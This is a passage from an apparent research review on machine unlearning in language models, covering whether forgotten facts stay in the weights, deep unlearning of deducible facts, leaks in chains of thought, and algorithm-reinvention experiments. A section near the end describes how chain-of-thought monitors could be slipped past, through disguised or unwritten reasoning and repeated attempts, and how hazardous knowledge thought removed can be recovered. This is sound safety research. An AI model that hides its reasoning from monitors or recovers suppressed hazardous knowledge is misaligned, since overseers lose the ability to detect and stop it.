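The reversed questions are easier, though. One asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and a model that knows of only one shuttle lost during launch can answer it without having stored the number. So the last column shows that the models still knew about the disaster, but not that they had kept every detail. When Peleg and colleagues included reversed questions in the unlearning, the figure for negative preference optimisation fell from 92% to 0%, while RMU's fell only to 96%. Negative preference optimisation had evidently blocked little beyond answers to the kind of question it was trained on.

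### Teaching the model some of the forgotten facts

One way to look for hidden facts is to retrain the unlearned model on them and measure how quickly its accuracy returns. But retraining also teaches the facts, so it isn't clear how quickly accuracy must return to show that the model still had them. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the facts and testing it on the others.

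In one test, researchers make a model unlearn 785 facts, then teach it 628 of them and ask about the other 157. If the unlearning removed the facts, learning the 628 should not help the model with the rest. If the unlearning only trained the model to withhold a certain kind of answer, teaching it to give 628 such answers may stop it from withholding the others.

This works only if the model can't infer the 157 facts from the 628. Suppose researchers teach the model that Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969, then ask it when Neil Armstrong first walked there. A right answer would show only that the model can infer the second fact from the first. Deeb and Roger therefore removed WMDP questions that relied on the same information as others or that tested skills. They also grouped the subjects in MMLU so that the taught and tested groups had little in common. A third set consisted of questions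 about the years of major twentieth-century events.

A fourth set gave invented people random birth years, so one person's year gives no clue to another's. As a check, Deeb and Roger taught some of these years to a model that had never seen any of the set. Its best score on the remaining people was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

They measured the result as

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts ÷ original model's accuracy on them

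with both models first trained on the 628. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of the unlearning so that accuracy on the material to be retained fell by no more than 5%. For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

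That figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 61.6%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing would leave 36.6 points for the unlearned model and 45 for the original, a recovery rate of about 81%. Each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to about 5.5 points. Neither the guessing nor the margin of error changes the conclusion that most of the information was still in the weights.

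Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU unlearning until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, accuracy on the unlearned historical dates returned to a high level.

The model had to learn the invented birthdays in an extra round of training before it could unlearn them. For these facts, the recovery rate was lower, below 35%, with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, but still high with RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that the extra training makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They tested only one such set, but the result is a reason for caution about TOFU, where the model also learns about invented authors in an extra round of training. A method could do well on TOFU and fail on facts from pre-training.

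They also checked that the test can find a fact they knew to be hidden. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays, until the model got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the frozen layers must still have contained the information. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%.

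A low recovery rate is harder to interpret. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, reteaching the model some of them might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't suit abilities, because it's hard to divide an ability such as programming into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

### Evidence from the weights

Some researchers looked directly for the stored knowledge in two open models and found groups of weights that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these weights and mostly stopped the model from using them. When the researchers disabled the weights, the model lost the knowledge, and deliberate attempts to extract it became much less successful.

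In a large model, it is hard to be sure of finding everything relevant to a concept. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks with only two layers, small enough for them to read the stored rules from the weights. Each network learned a formula such as "A, B, C and D are all true, or E, F, G and H are all true". They treated each group of conditions as one concept and erased one concept.

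They tried gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on examples of the concept, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, here using only examples that don't involve the erased concept. After applying each method, they trained the network again and counted how many passes through the data it took to recognise at least 80% of the examples of the erased concept.

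| Method | Change in the weights | Passes when trained on the erased concept | Passes when trained only on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 37, in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 14, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 0.989 to 1.013 | 17 | Not within 60 |

The change in the weights is measured as a cosine distance, which is 0 when the old and new weights point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated. After gradient ascent, the network no longer recognised the concept, yet its weights had barely moved. In many runs the concept returned even though the new training did not include it. The weights also moved back almost exactly along the line of the original change, which one would not expect from random drift.

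The large distance after distillation is weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because a new network would probably arrange its weights differently even if it had learned the whole formula. It is more convincing that the concept didn't come back when the network was trained on the other concepts. These networks are tiny, and Kodama and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to larger models.

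Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found something similar in a small language model. They trained one model on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one, on Korean text as well as English, until their outputs matched almost perfectly. When they then trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and had also been trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

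So a model can behave as if it had never trained on the forget set and still retain much of what it learned there. The bilingual model would have passed a retraining standard that compares only outputs.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, draw a similar conclusion from image classifiers. They used several methods to unlearn one class of images, then tried to recover it through limited changes to the weights. Most of the unlearned classifiers responded quite differently from a retrained one. The researchers propose judging unlearning also by the models that can be reached by changing the weights slightly. The comparison with retraining is essential because a large enough change can teach any model the material, including one that never saw it.

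### How the model learned the fact

Whether unlearning works also depends on the text the model learned from. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) trained models on invented biographies and varied only how the text presented the facts. They then used gradient ascent or task vectors to unlearn some of the facts.

Facts that appeared in the training text in three wordings were harder to unlearn than facts that appeared in one. Unlearning worked better when only the facts to be retained had three wordings. It also worked better when all the facts had three, perhaps because the model then stores facts in a more orderly way. Three wordings also add text about each fact, so some of the difference may come from repetition.

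The layout of the passages mattered more. In one of the biographies, Richard Perry was born in 1956 in Maryland, works as an airline pilot and has four sons. When Wu and colleagues tried to unlearn single facts from passages like this, the models usually lost the neighbouring facts about as fast as the intended ones. Unlearning whole passages worked better, and so did unlearning single facts when each had its own sentence.

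This complicates privacy requests, since a person may want a model to forget their birth date but not their career, and the two often appear in the same paragraph. Wu and colleagues suggest separating material that somebody may later want removed, though they admit that developers can't always predict what that will be. They measured forgetting by the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so their results show which facts are easier to block but not whether any were removed from the weights.

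### Filtering and distillation

The most direct remedy is to keep the material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pre-training data gives openly released models safeguards that resist tampering. A model never trained on a fact has nothing to suppress, although it may still be able to infer the fact from others. But filtering has to happen before training, and a person or program has to check the entire dataset. Li and colleagues also point out that users can restore hazardous knowledge by training the model on it, which unlearning can't prevent either.

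Lee and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy based on distillation. They first suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method. Then they damage the model's weights by setting

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

and train the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The model has to relearn what it can do from the suppressed model's outputs, which no longer show the unwanted ability. If α and β are both 1, the model starts again from random weights. A larger α makes the ability harder to bring back and costs more computing.

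They tried this on small models that were to forget Korean, or multiplication and division. The comparison with retraining came out as follows:

| Method | Training data to label | Computing needed | How fast the ability returns with new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | About 0.01% | Very little | Fast |
| Unlearning, partial reset and distillation | About 0.01% | 60% to 80% of full retraining at the strongest setting | About as slowly as after full retraining, at the strongest setting |
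| Filtering and full retraining | All of it | All of it | Slowly |

The last row assumes a perfect filter, which nobody has for real pre-training data. The result in the second row depends on how well the first step worked. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and distillation from that model gave weaker results.

On WMDP, the advantage was smaller. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and the hazardous knowledge returned more slowly than after ordinary unlearning. But the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. The researchers think they distilled too briefly, using text equal to 0.015% of the original training data. They may be right, but someone would need to test longer distillation on a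 large model to find out. Many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning before that step would add little to the cost.

### Whether to call it unlearning

Yoon and colleagues think researchers use "unlearning" for too many different things. They would keep the word for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a specific set of data. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation would then usually count as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and training a model to say "I don't know" as refusal. They approve of TOFU's comparison with a retrained model but complain that later papers often leave it out. They think WMDP measures how well a method suppresses a capability.

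Yoon and colleagues are particularly worried about abilities that a model gains from the data. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission, and later has to make it unlearn them. The model could refuse every question from that set and still be better at mathematics because it was trained on the solutions. A model retrained without them wouldn't have that improvement, so a properly unlearned one shouldn't either. A test that only repeats the original questions would miss the improvement. They therefore want tests on new problems of the same kind, and checks on whether the model regains the ability with further training more easily than the retrained model acquires it.

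Many people who deploy models only need them to stop disclosing something. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often enough, but they want researchers to call it non-disclosure. They answer the objection that nobody can retrain a frontier model for comparison by suggesting the best available substitute, such as a version of the model saved before it trained on the forget set. They would also accept "unlearning" as a general term if researchers added a qualifier and tested for the kind of unlearning it specifies.

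That compromise seems sensible, since the word is probably too common to reclaim. It would also help with cases that the retraining standard doesn't fit. Someone who wants a model to forget a hazardous recipe doesn't care which document it came from. If a developer removes the influence of one document but another in the training data also contains the recipe, the model can exactly match one retrained without the first document and remain just as dangerous.

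## Is a fact forgotten if the model can still work it out?

A model can lose a stored fact completely and still give the right answer. For example, it may no longer store a woman's birth year but still calculate it from her age in a particular year. Wu, Yadav and colleagues call this superficial unlearning in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024). In deep unlearning, the model also loses enough related facts that nobody could deduce the target fact from what remains.

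They write each fact as a relation between two things, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts it lost in unlearning, and R a list of rules. The deductive closure of a set of facts, written Ω, is the set together with everything that follows from it under the rules. A method deeply unlearns a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

which means that k is not among the remaining facts and doesn't follow from them. With a fixed list of rules about a fixed group of people, the closure is finite, so the definition avoids the problem of logical omniscience.

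Deep unlearning is stricter than the retraining standard. A model retrained without the sentence that names Wyatt as Camila's child would fully meet the retraining standard, but it would fail at deep unlearning because it could still deduce the relationship from other sentences.

### Camila, Xavier and Wyatt

Suppose a model knows ten facts. Seven have nothing to do with this family, and the other three are:

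- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Camila's child is Wyatt.

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Wyatt is Camila's child. The model also stores the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. The only rule for deducing facts is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. Deleting only the target fact isn't enough, because the two facts about Xavier imply it. The developer also has to delete one of those two, and either will do. A deep unlearning set is minimal if deleting all of it prevents the target from being deduced but deleting only part of it doesn't. This example has two minimal sets, each containing the target and one fact about Xavier.

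Wu and colleagues compare the facts that a method deleted with whichever minimal set U* they cover best:

recall score = |U ∩ U*| ÷ |U*|

accuracy = facts outside U* that the model still knows ÷ all facts outside U*

| What the method deletes | Recall score | Accuracy | Is the target out of reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camila's child | 1/2 | 8/8 | No |
| Camila's husband | 1/2 | 8/8 | No |
| Camila's child and husband | 2/2 | 8/8 | Yes |
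| All three family facts | 2/2 | 7/8 | Yes |
| Camila's child and husband, and two unrelated facts | 2/2 | 6/8 | Yes |

The rule isn't strictly valid, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier relationship. Someone who applies it is making a very good guess, but even that may be a problem for a person trying to keep a family connection private.

The minimal sets are harder to find when there are more rules. The fact that Wyatt is Camila's child also follows if Camila is his mother, or if she is his sister's mother. The developer has to block every such deduction, and the premises may themselves follow from other facts. Finding the best-matching set is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

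Wu and colleagues use a random search instead. Their program starts with the target and finds every combination of facts that implies it. From each combination it picks one fact to delete, unless it has already picked one. It then does the same for each fact it picked, since other facts could imply that one too. Finally, it restores any fact it can without making the target deducible again. Running the search several times gave 6 to 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts in their dataset. The search can still miss the best match, so the recall score may be too low.

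### Unlearning one family relationship

The dataset, EDU-RELAT, describes 100 invented people. It has 400 family relationships, 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules about families. Wu and colleagues trained four models on these facts and then used four methods to unlearn a single relationship at a time, 55 in all. They varied the strength of each method and recorded the accuracy when the recall score was at least 0.8:

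| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Who's Harry Potter trains a copy of the model further on the target, then avoids the words that the copy now favours. Its average recall score stayed low however strongly the researchers applied it. The best result in the table is gradient ascent on Llama 2, where the model still lost 23% of the other facts when forgetting one relationship. Gradient ascent could delete the target alone with little other damage, but deep unlearning can require a model to lose more than ten facts. The damage was greatest among family relationships. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical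 facts but only about 60% of the family ones.

These figures probably understate the damage. A method has deeply unlearned a fact only when it has deleted every fact in some minimal set, and a recall score of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that. Reaching 0.8 requires deleting the whole set if it has four facts or fewer, but if it has ten, a method can reach 0.8 and leave two. The target is then either still stored or still deducible, unless the search overlooked a better match.

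The larger models kept more of their other facts. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models better capture how facts are connected, but they tested only four models from three families, so the cause could easily be something else. They also count a fact as lost if the model answers a question about it incorrectly, so they can't tell whether the fact was removed or only suppressed.

### What deleting the premises costs

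To stop a model from inferring a fact, a developer has to damage its knowledge of the premises, some of which people will want to use. Choosing carefully which premises to remove should reduce the damage, and Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* with facts from the Harry Potter books. For example, if a model forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, it can still infer it from the facts that Arthur is Ron's father and Ginny's father.

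Their method searches the model for chains of facts that lead from Ron to Ginny. It prompts the model for facts about each character, and uses a lens on the model's internal activity to find characters missing from the answers. Another language model then checks whether each chain supports the target. Finally, the method looks for the set of facts with the lowest total confidence whose deletion would break every chain. If the model's confidence is 90% that Arthur is Ron's father and 60% that he is Ginny's, the method deletes the fact about Ginny.

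They score each chain by its weakest fact. If the model now gets any fact in the chain wrong, the chain scores 1. Otherwise the score is

1 − lowest confidence after unlearning ÷ lowest confidence before

so a chain whose weakest fact falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.25. With gradient ascent and 100 targets, they got these results on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and Qwen3.5, one from Alibaba:

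| Model and facts unlearned | Chains broken | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B), targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma 4, targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4, targets and cheapest cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B), targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3.5, targets and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
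| Qwen3.5, targets and cheapest cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |

Deleting all the supporting facts lowered Gemma's general knowledge score only from 0.760 to 0.738, but its scores for nearby facts and reasoning fell to zero. Its perfect score for broken chains is therefore poor evidence of precise forgetting, because its answers about nearby facts all changed too. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage but left many chains partly intact. On Qwen with gradient ascent, it preserved only slightly more nearby facts than deleting all the supporting facts did. With negative preference optimisation and extra training on retained material, it did much better, keeping 0.891 of the nearby facts compared with 0.613.

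Unlearning only the targets already broke most of the chains on Qwen. The targets were the 100 facts with the most supporting chains, all from the same books, so some of them were probably premises for others.

The cut can only break the chains that the search finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, which covered 93 of the 100 targets, while a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794. The cut also worked less well for larger requests. On Qwen, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps partly because the search missed more chains for the extra targets.

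### Whether the model makes the deduction itself

Wu and colleagues use a program to work out what follows from the facts a model still gives. Wang, Niu and colleagues measure the model's confidence in the supporting facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) takes connected facts from the unlearned model and has another language model judge whether they imply the target. It concludes that developers often overestimate how well unlearning has worked. All this evidence concerns what an outsider could deduce after extracting the premises, and the model itself may never combine them.

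Models often fail to combine facts they know. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models knew two facts but still failed the question that combined them. In some cases, the model retrieved the item linking the two facts, but its later layers didn't use it. A model may therefore be unable to deduce a target fact that follows from what it knows, especially if it has to answer immediately.

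A model can also work out a target in ways that no one has listed as rules. In EDU-RELAT, nearly everyone has their father's surname, and most people were born in the same state as a parent. None of the 48 rules uses these patterns, but a model could use them to guess who belongs to which family. So even with a perfect recall score, the model may still be able to work out the answer.

To find out what a model can do, one has to question the model. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 15 unlearning methods this way on three datasets. They found that unlearned models could still recall paraphrased answers and that the target facts were still present in the models' middle layers. An earlier version of the paper, by Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), explains the questions with the example of a model that has to forget that Prince William is the son of Prince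 Charles:

| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Different name | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? |
| Reversed | Who is the father of Prince William? |
| One further step | When is Prince Charles's son's birthday? |

The reversed question asks for a fact that implies the target, so a model that answers it has kept a premise. The birthday question instead uses the forgotten fact to reach another. A right answer suggests that the model can still get from Charles to William, or has stored the birthday under "Charles's son". It doesn't show that the model could derive the forgotten fact from its premises. The example is also flawed because Charles has two sons, so a model that had forgotten William could correctly give Harry's birthday.

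Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, used six forms of indirect question, mostly with the forgotten fact as a hidden step. For example, a model that has to forget that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France gets the question of which continent he held citizenship in. Other questions give an alias, rule out the alternatives, or reason back from something that isn't the case. The researchers tested six methods on three models and measured

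forget quality = 1 − accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before

Forget quality depended heavily on the form of the question. On Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent scored 72% on direct questions and 83% on simple chains like the one about Louis Joseph, but only 33% on questions that rule out alternatives. The task-vector method scored 64% on simple chains and 28% on questions that reason backwards. A benchmark with only direct questions and simple chains would have made both methods look much better.

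Some of the scores are hard to interpret. A method that changes what the model pays attention to had a forget quality of −44% on backward questions, which means the model got more of them right after unlearning. Unlearning is very unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of the facts, so it may have changed how the model guesses or interprets the questions. And if a question rules out every alternative by name, a model may be able to answer it without knowing the forgotten fact. Testing a model that never learned the fact would show how many right answers to expect from guessing.

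High forget quality can also come from general damage to the model. In one setting, PALU, a method that changes the first few words of an answer, halved Llama's score on a reasoning test. A model that damaged will fail multi-step questions whether or not it has forgotten anything.

### Forgotten facts in the chain of thought

Models that write out their reasoning are more likely to connect separate facts, and that reasoning can also reveal facts they were trained to forget. *R-TOFU* (2025) tests this with invented authors and chains of thought about them. Training a model to withhold or change only its final answer left the facts in its reasoning. Among the approaches based on gradient ascent, training on the chain of thought alone gave the best balance. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, this approach also worked best on the final answers.

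*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found the same problem with WMDP's questions on hazardous subjects. After unlearning with RMU, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters still wrote sensitive material before its answer. RMU and negative preference optimisation also made the model worse at mathematics and science.

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) proposes a method that scrambles the model's internal activity while it reasons about a forbidden subject. In tests on R-TOFU, the model's reasoning broke down on 95% to 100% of questions about forgotten authors. In one case, the model repeated fragments of text indefinitely instead of answering.

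Maccoby and Wang's own system doesn't change the model's weights. A small classifier checks the chain of thought one sentence at a time. At the first sentence that reveals a forgotten fact, the system cuts the chain off, inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets the model continue. Maccoby and Wang report that this stopped every leak in the answers and nearly all in the reasoning. They acknowledge that the system suppresses facts by design. The developer also has to train the classifier on the material that the model is supposed to forget.

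These leaks are evidence of recall rather than derivation, because a model can't work out the title of an invented author's book from other facts. Even recall can be hard to establish. In an example from *REDaCT*, a model that has to forget an author called Kalkidan Abera is asked what led her to write in the health genre. In its chain of thought, the model says she is an Ethiopian author of health books and names one of them. The question had already mentioned health, and the model could have guessed Ethiopia from her name, so only the title is good evidence of a leak. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) examines how measurements like these can go wrong.

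A better test of derivation would use a fact that follows from others. The tester would delete that fact from the model, check that the model still knows the premises, and ask for the fact with thinking switched on. The tester would also ask a second model that had learned the premises but never the fact itself, to measure how often a model can derive it. If both models did equally well, the unlearned model would probably be deriving the fact. If the unlearned model did much better, it would probably have kept some of what it was supposed to forget.

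### Privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge

Whether a developer should go as far as deep unlearning depends on what the request is for. Qian and colleagues limit their conclusions to facts, because private data, copyrighted passages and harmful behaviour may work differently inside a model.

A privacy request usually concerns the influence of particular data. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider this the most viable use of unlearning, because the developer can identify the data to remove. They also point out that laws such as the EU's GDPR treat data as either deleted or not, while existing tests can only estimate the probability that the information is gone. The person may still object to a model that meets the retraining standard if it can work out what was in her records.

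In the family example, Camila's marriage is a fact about her, so the developer can delete it along with the target at her request, without changing Wyatt's record. The model can then no longer deduce the target. If all the premises are facts about other people, deleting them would make the model less accurate about people who never asked for it. Blocking the answer then seems better, even though it leaves the information in the weights.

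Copyright complaints are mostly about expression. A publisher whose history book appears word for word in a model's answers wants that to stop, but the model can retain the dates of the battles. Deep unlearning would be the wrong standard here, because it would remove other facts about the war so that nobody could deduce the contents of one book. A suitable test would check whether the model can still reproduce long passages, including when someone gives it the opening words or asks for a close paraphrase. A complaint about an ability the model gained from the material is, again, about the influence of data.

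With hazardous knowledge, the concern is what the model enables someone to do, so it matters a lot whether the model can still work out the answer. Deep unlearning is also hardest to define for this kind of knowledge, because nobody can list all the inferences that a capable model might make in chemistry or programming, as Wu and colleagues could with their 48 rules about families. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which can be a single fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge from different fields. A model that has unlearned a particular way of breaking into a computer might rebuild the method from basic programming concepts, and deleting those concepts would make the model useless as a programmer.

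### Whether a capable model would work it out again

Even if a developer can't stop a model from working out every dangerous conclusion, removing information that would be very hard to rediscover may still be worthwhile. Examples include arbitrary facts, such as passwords, and experimental results that nobody could predict. A developer could keep one version of a model with such information and give most users a version without it. Deeb and Roger's retraining test suits this kind of information because the test requires facts that don't imply one another.

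The usual objection to unlearning is that a sufficiently capable model will re-derive what it has unlearned from general reasoning and related knowledge, or look it up with its tools. This objection is strong for facts that follow easily from common knowledge, but much weaker for arbitrary facts that the model can't search for or discover by experiment. Models can work out more as they improve, so a developer who relies on unlearning has to keep checking which facts are still hard to rediscover.

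Defenders of unlearning reply that re-derivation takes time and visible reasoning. A model that can't recall a dangerous procedure immediately may need a long chain of thought to reconstruct it, which gives a monitoring system a chance to detect and stop it, and the model more chances to make a mistake. On this view, unlearning doesn't have to make re-derivation impossible, because it works together with controls on how people use the model.

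This reply is convincing for long derivations but much less so for short ones. Working out who Camila's child is from who her husband is takes two facts and one rule, and models can make inferences of about that length without writing anything down. If a model did this after unlearning the conclusion, a monitor would have no written reasoning to read.

A monitor that stops every suspicious chain of thought may favour the ones it fails to recognise, whether by luck or because the model has disguised them. This puts pressure on the model only if developers use the monitor's decisions in training, but a user can keep trying either way. If a monitor catches 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

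Training a model to keep supposedly forgotten material out of its chain of thought may leave it still using the material without showing it, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could miss it. Hiding private facts from the reader may be the whole aim, but for hazardous knowledge it would be safer to keep the reasoning readable and show it only to the monitor.

### Knowledge with more than one use

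Dual-use knowledge, which people can use for good or harm, limits what a developer can reasonably delete. A security engineer needs to know in detail how attacks work to prevent them, and an attacker can use the same details. Barez and colleagues argue that whether such knowledge is safe depends on who is using it and why, which a method that deletes it for everyone can't take into account.

Deleting this knowledge may also make the model less safe. A model that has lost its knowledge of a type of security flaw may miss it in a user's program or introduce it into new code. A model without knowledge of which chemicals are dangerous together may fail to refuse a request or warn the person making it. Barez and colleagues also worry that a model that has unlearned one way of making a harmful substance could arrive at another that is harder to detect. This possibility would need testing on particular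 models.

They conclude that dual-use knowledge needs access controls. A developer could give verified security professionals a model that has the knowledge and give everyone else one that doesn't. Unlearning would help make the restricted version, but the developer would still have to check that users are who they claim to be and protect the unrestricted model's weights from theft.

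## Can deleting a result show whether a model could have found it?

Most famous results are in the training data, so a model that states one may only be reciting it. If researchers could delete the result and the model then found it again, recitation would no longer explain the answer. Someone testing whether models can make discoveries would like to see this happen, while a developer who makes a model forget a hazardous method hopes it won't.

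### Regenerating a deleted belief

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a test like this for people in *Truly Part Of You* (2007). He describes a program that stores the statement that seven plus six is thirteen. If someone deletes the statement, the program can't get it back until a person enters it again. Someone who believes that light is waves only because a physicist said so is in much the same position. Yudkowsky recommends asking how you would regenerate anything you know if it disappeared from your mind.

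He thinks deeper deletion makes a stricter test. If he lost every proof of Pythagoras's theorem, he expects he could prove it again. If he also lost the theorem, he is less sure he would notice there was anything to prove. He thinks he could still find the third side of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 if somebody told him it could be calculated, but that is a hint, because knowing that an answer exists is part of the discovery. He then considers losing the idea of mathematical proof, which somebody once had to invent.

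A later defender of the test conceded that it becomes useless when too much is deleted, since a mind with nothing left in it can't regenerate anything. One can still compare people by how much they could recover and how deep a deletion they could recover it from. A reader of the essay objected that nobody can derive the Spanish word for "desk" from anything else. Failing to regenerate an arbitrary fact like this doesn't show poor understanding.

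Another reader derived the quadratic formula many years after learning algebra, but couldn't tell how much faint memories had helped. Similarly, if a model derives a result after unlearning it, we can't be sure how much any remaining traces of the result helped.

### Unlearning as ablation

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a version of the test for language models. (An ablation removes part of a system to find out what that part contributes.) A researcher would take these steps:

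1. Choose a result, such as a theorem or an algorithm.
2. List its "forget-closure", which includes statements and proofs of the result, paraphrases, supporting lemmas, longer chains of reasoning that lead to it, and equivalent formulations.
3. Unlearn everything on the list, then look for leftovers with indirect questions, probes of the model's internal activity, and a little retraining to see whether the material comes back.
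4. Give the model permitted axioms and tools, ask it to derive the result, and let a program judge the answer.

For a theorem, the judge could be Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. For an algorithm, it could be a set of hidden tests. Yang's forget-closure mostly contains things that lead to the result, whereas a deductive closure contains what follows from it.

Yang ran no experiment, but expects that success would be evidence that the model can generate knowledge and that failure would reveal a limit. Both conclusions depend on deleting the right amount. If the deletion is incomplete, which is common with current unlearning methods, the model may recite what is left and appear to have made a discovery. If the deletion goes too far, the model may fail because it has lost tools that any discoverer would have had.

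### Twenty algorithms

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) carried out part of Yang's proposal. They suppressed recall of 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, in three small open models, but didn't try to delete the ideas that lead to each algorithm. Nobody seems to have tried the full version yet.

The researchers first trained each model to refuse questions about the algorithm. They then rewarded it for readable responses that, according to another language model, didn't reveal the algorithm. Afterwards, the three models revealed the algorithm they had been trained to withhold in an average of 4% to 10% of responses to test questions. The researchers then set each model a programming problem that called for the algorithm, such as finding shortest routes within a stated running time. The model could run code, submit programs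 and get feedback on failures from a copy of itself. It had 128 attempts at each algorithm.

The two models that think before answering had succeeded in about 80% of attempts before unlearning. Afterwards, they succeeded in 30% and 35%. None of the three models recovered nine of the algorithms without hints. The results for five algorithms on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one of those two models, show why the averages are hard to interpret:

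| Algorithm and what it finds | Before, no hint | After, no hint | Before, with steps described | After, with steps described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (the run of numbers with the largest total) | 100.0% | 96.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Moore vote (an item that fills over half a list) | 96.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (a word in a text) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 56.2% |
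| Hierholzer (a route that uses every link once) | 42.2% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 4.7% |
| Strassen (the product of two grids of numbers) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 25.0% |

The Moore vote algorithm provides the best evidence that a model couldn't find an idea. The algorithm finds the item that fills more than half of a list. It keeps one item and a count, adding one when the same item appears again and subtracting one when a different item appears. When the count is zero, it switches to the next item. The majority item is always the one left at the end, because there aren't enough other items to cancel it out. The unlearned model never produced this algorithm on its own, but it always succeeded when the researchers described the steps.

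Even here, another explanation is possible. Training a model not to reveal an algorithm could also make it less likely to write that algorithm when it derives it by reasoning, and a hint that spells out the steps might reverse this effect. Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by leaving the programming problems out of the unlearning.

The failure on Hierholzer's algorithm is much weaker evidence. The unlearned model could hardly write the program even when given the steps, so it had lost more than the idea. The original model had also failed on Strassen's algorithm without hints. The success on Kadane's algorithm is just as hard to interpret, because the algorithm may be simple enough to derive, or the model may still have had it stored.

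After unlearning Dijkstra's shortest-route algorithm, Gemma-4-12B, the other thinking model, improved from 52.3% to 88.3% on the problem that called for it. Losing the algorithm can't explain that improvement. When Gemma unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, which matches workers to jobs at the lowest cost, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 53.3%. A model damaged that much might fail to invent something it could have invented before.

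Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent these algorithms, because any leftover memory should help. That would be right if unlearning did no other damage. The number of attempts also matters, because a discovery only has to happen once. A model that produces the right idea once in 1,000 attempts has an 88% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 5,000.

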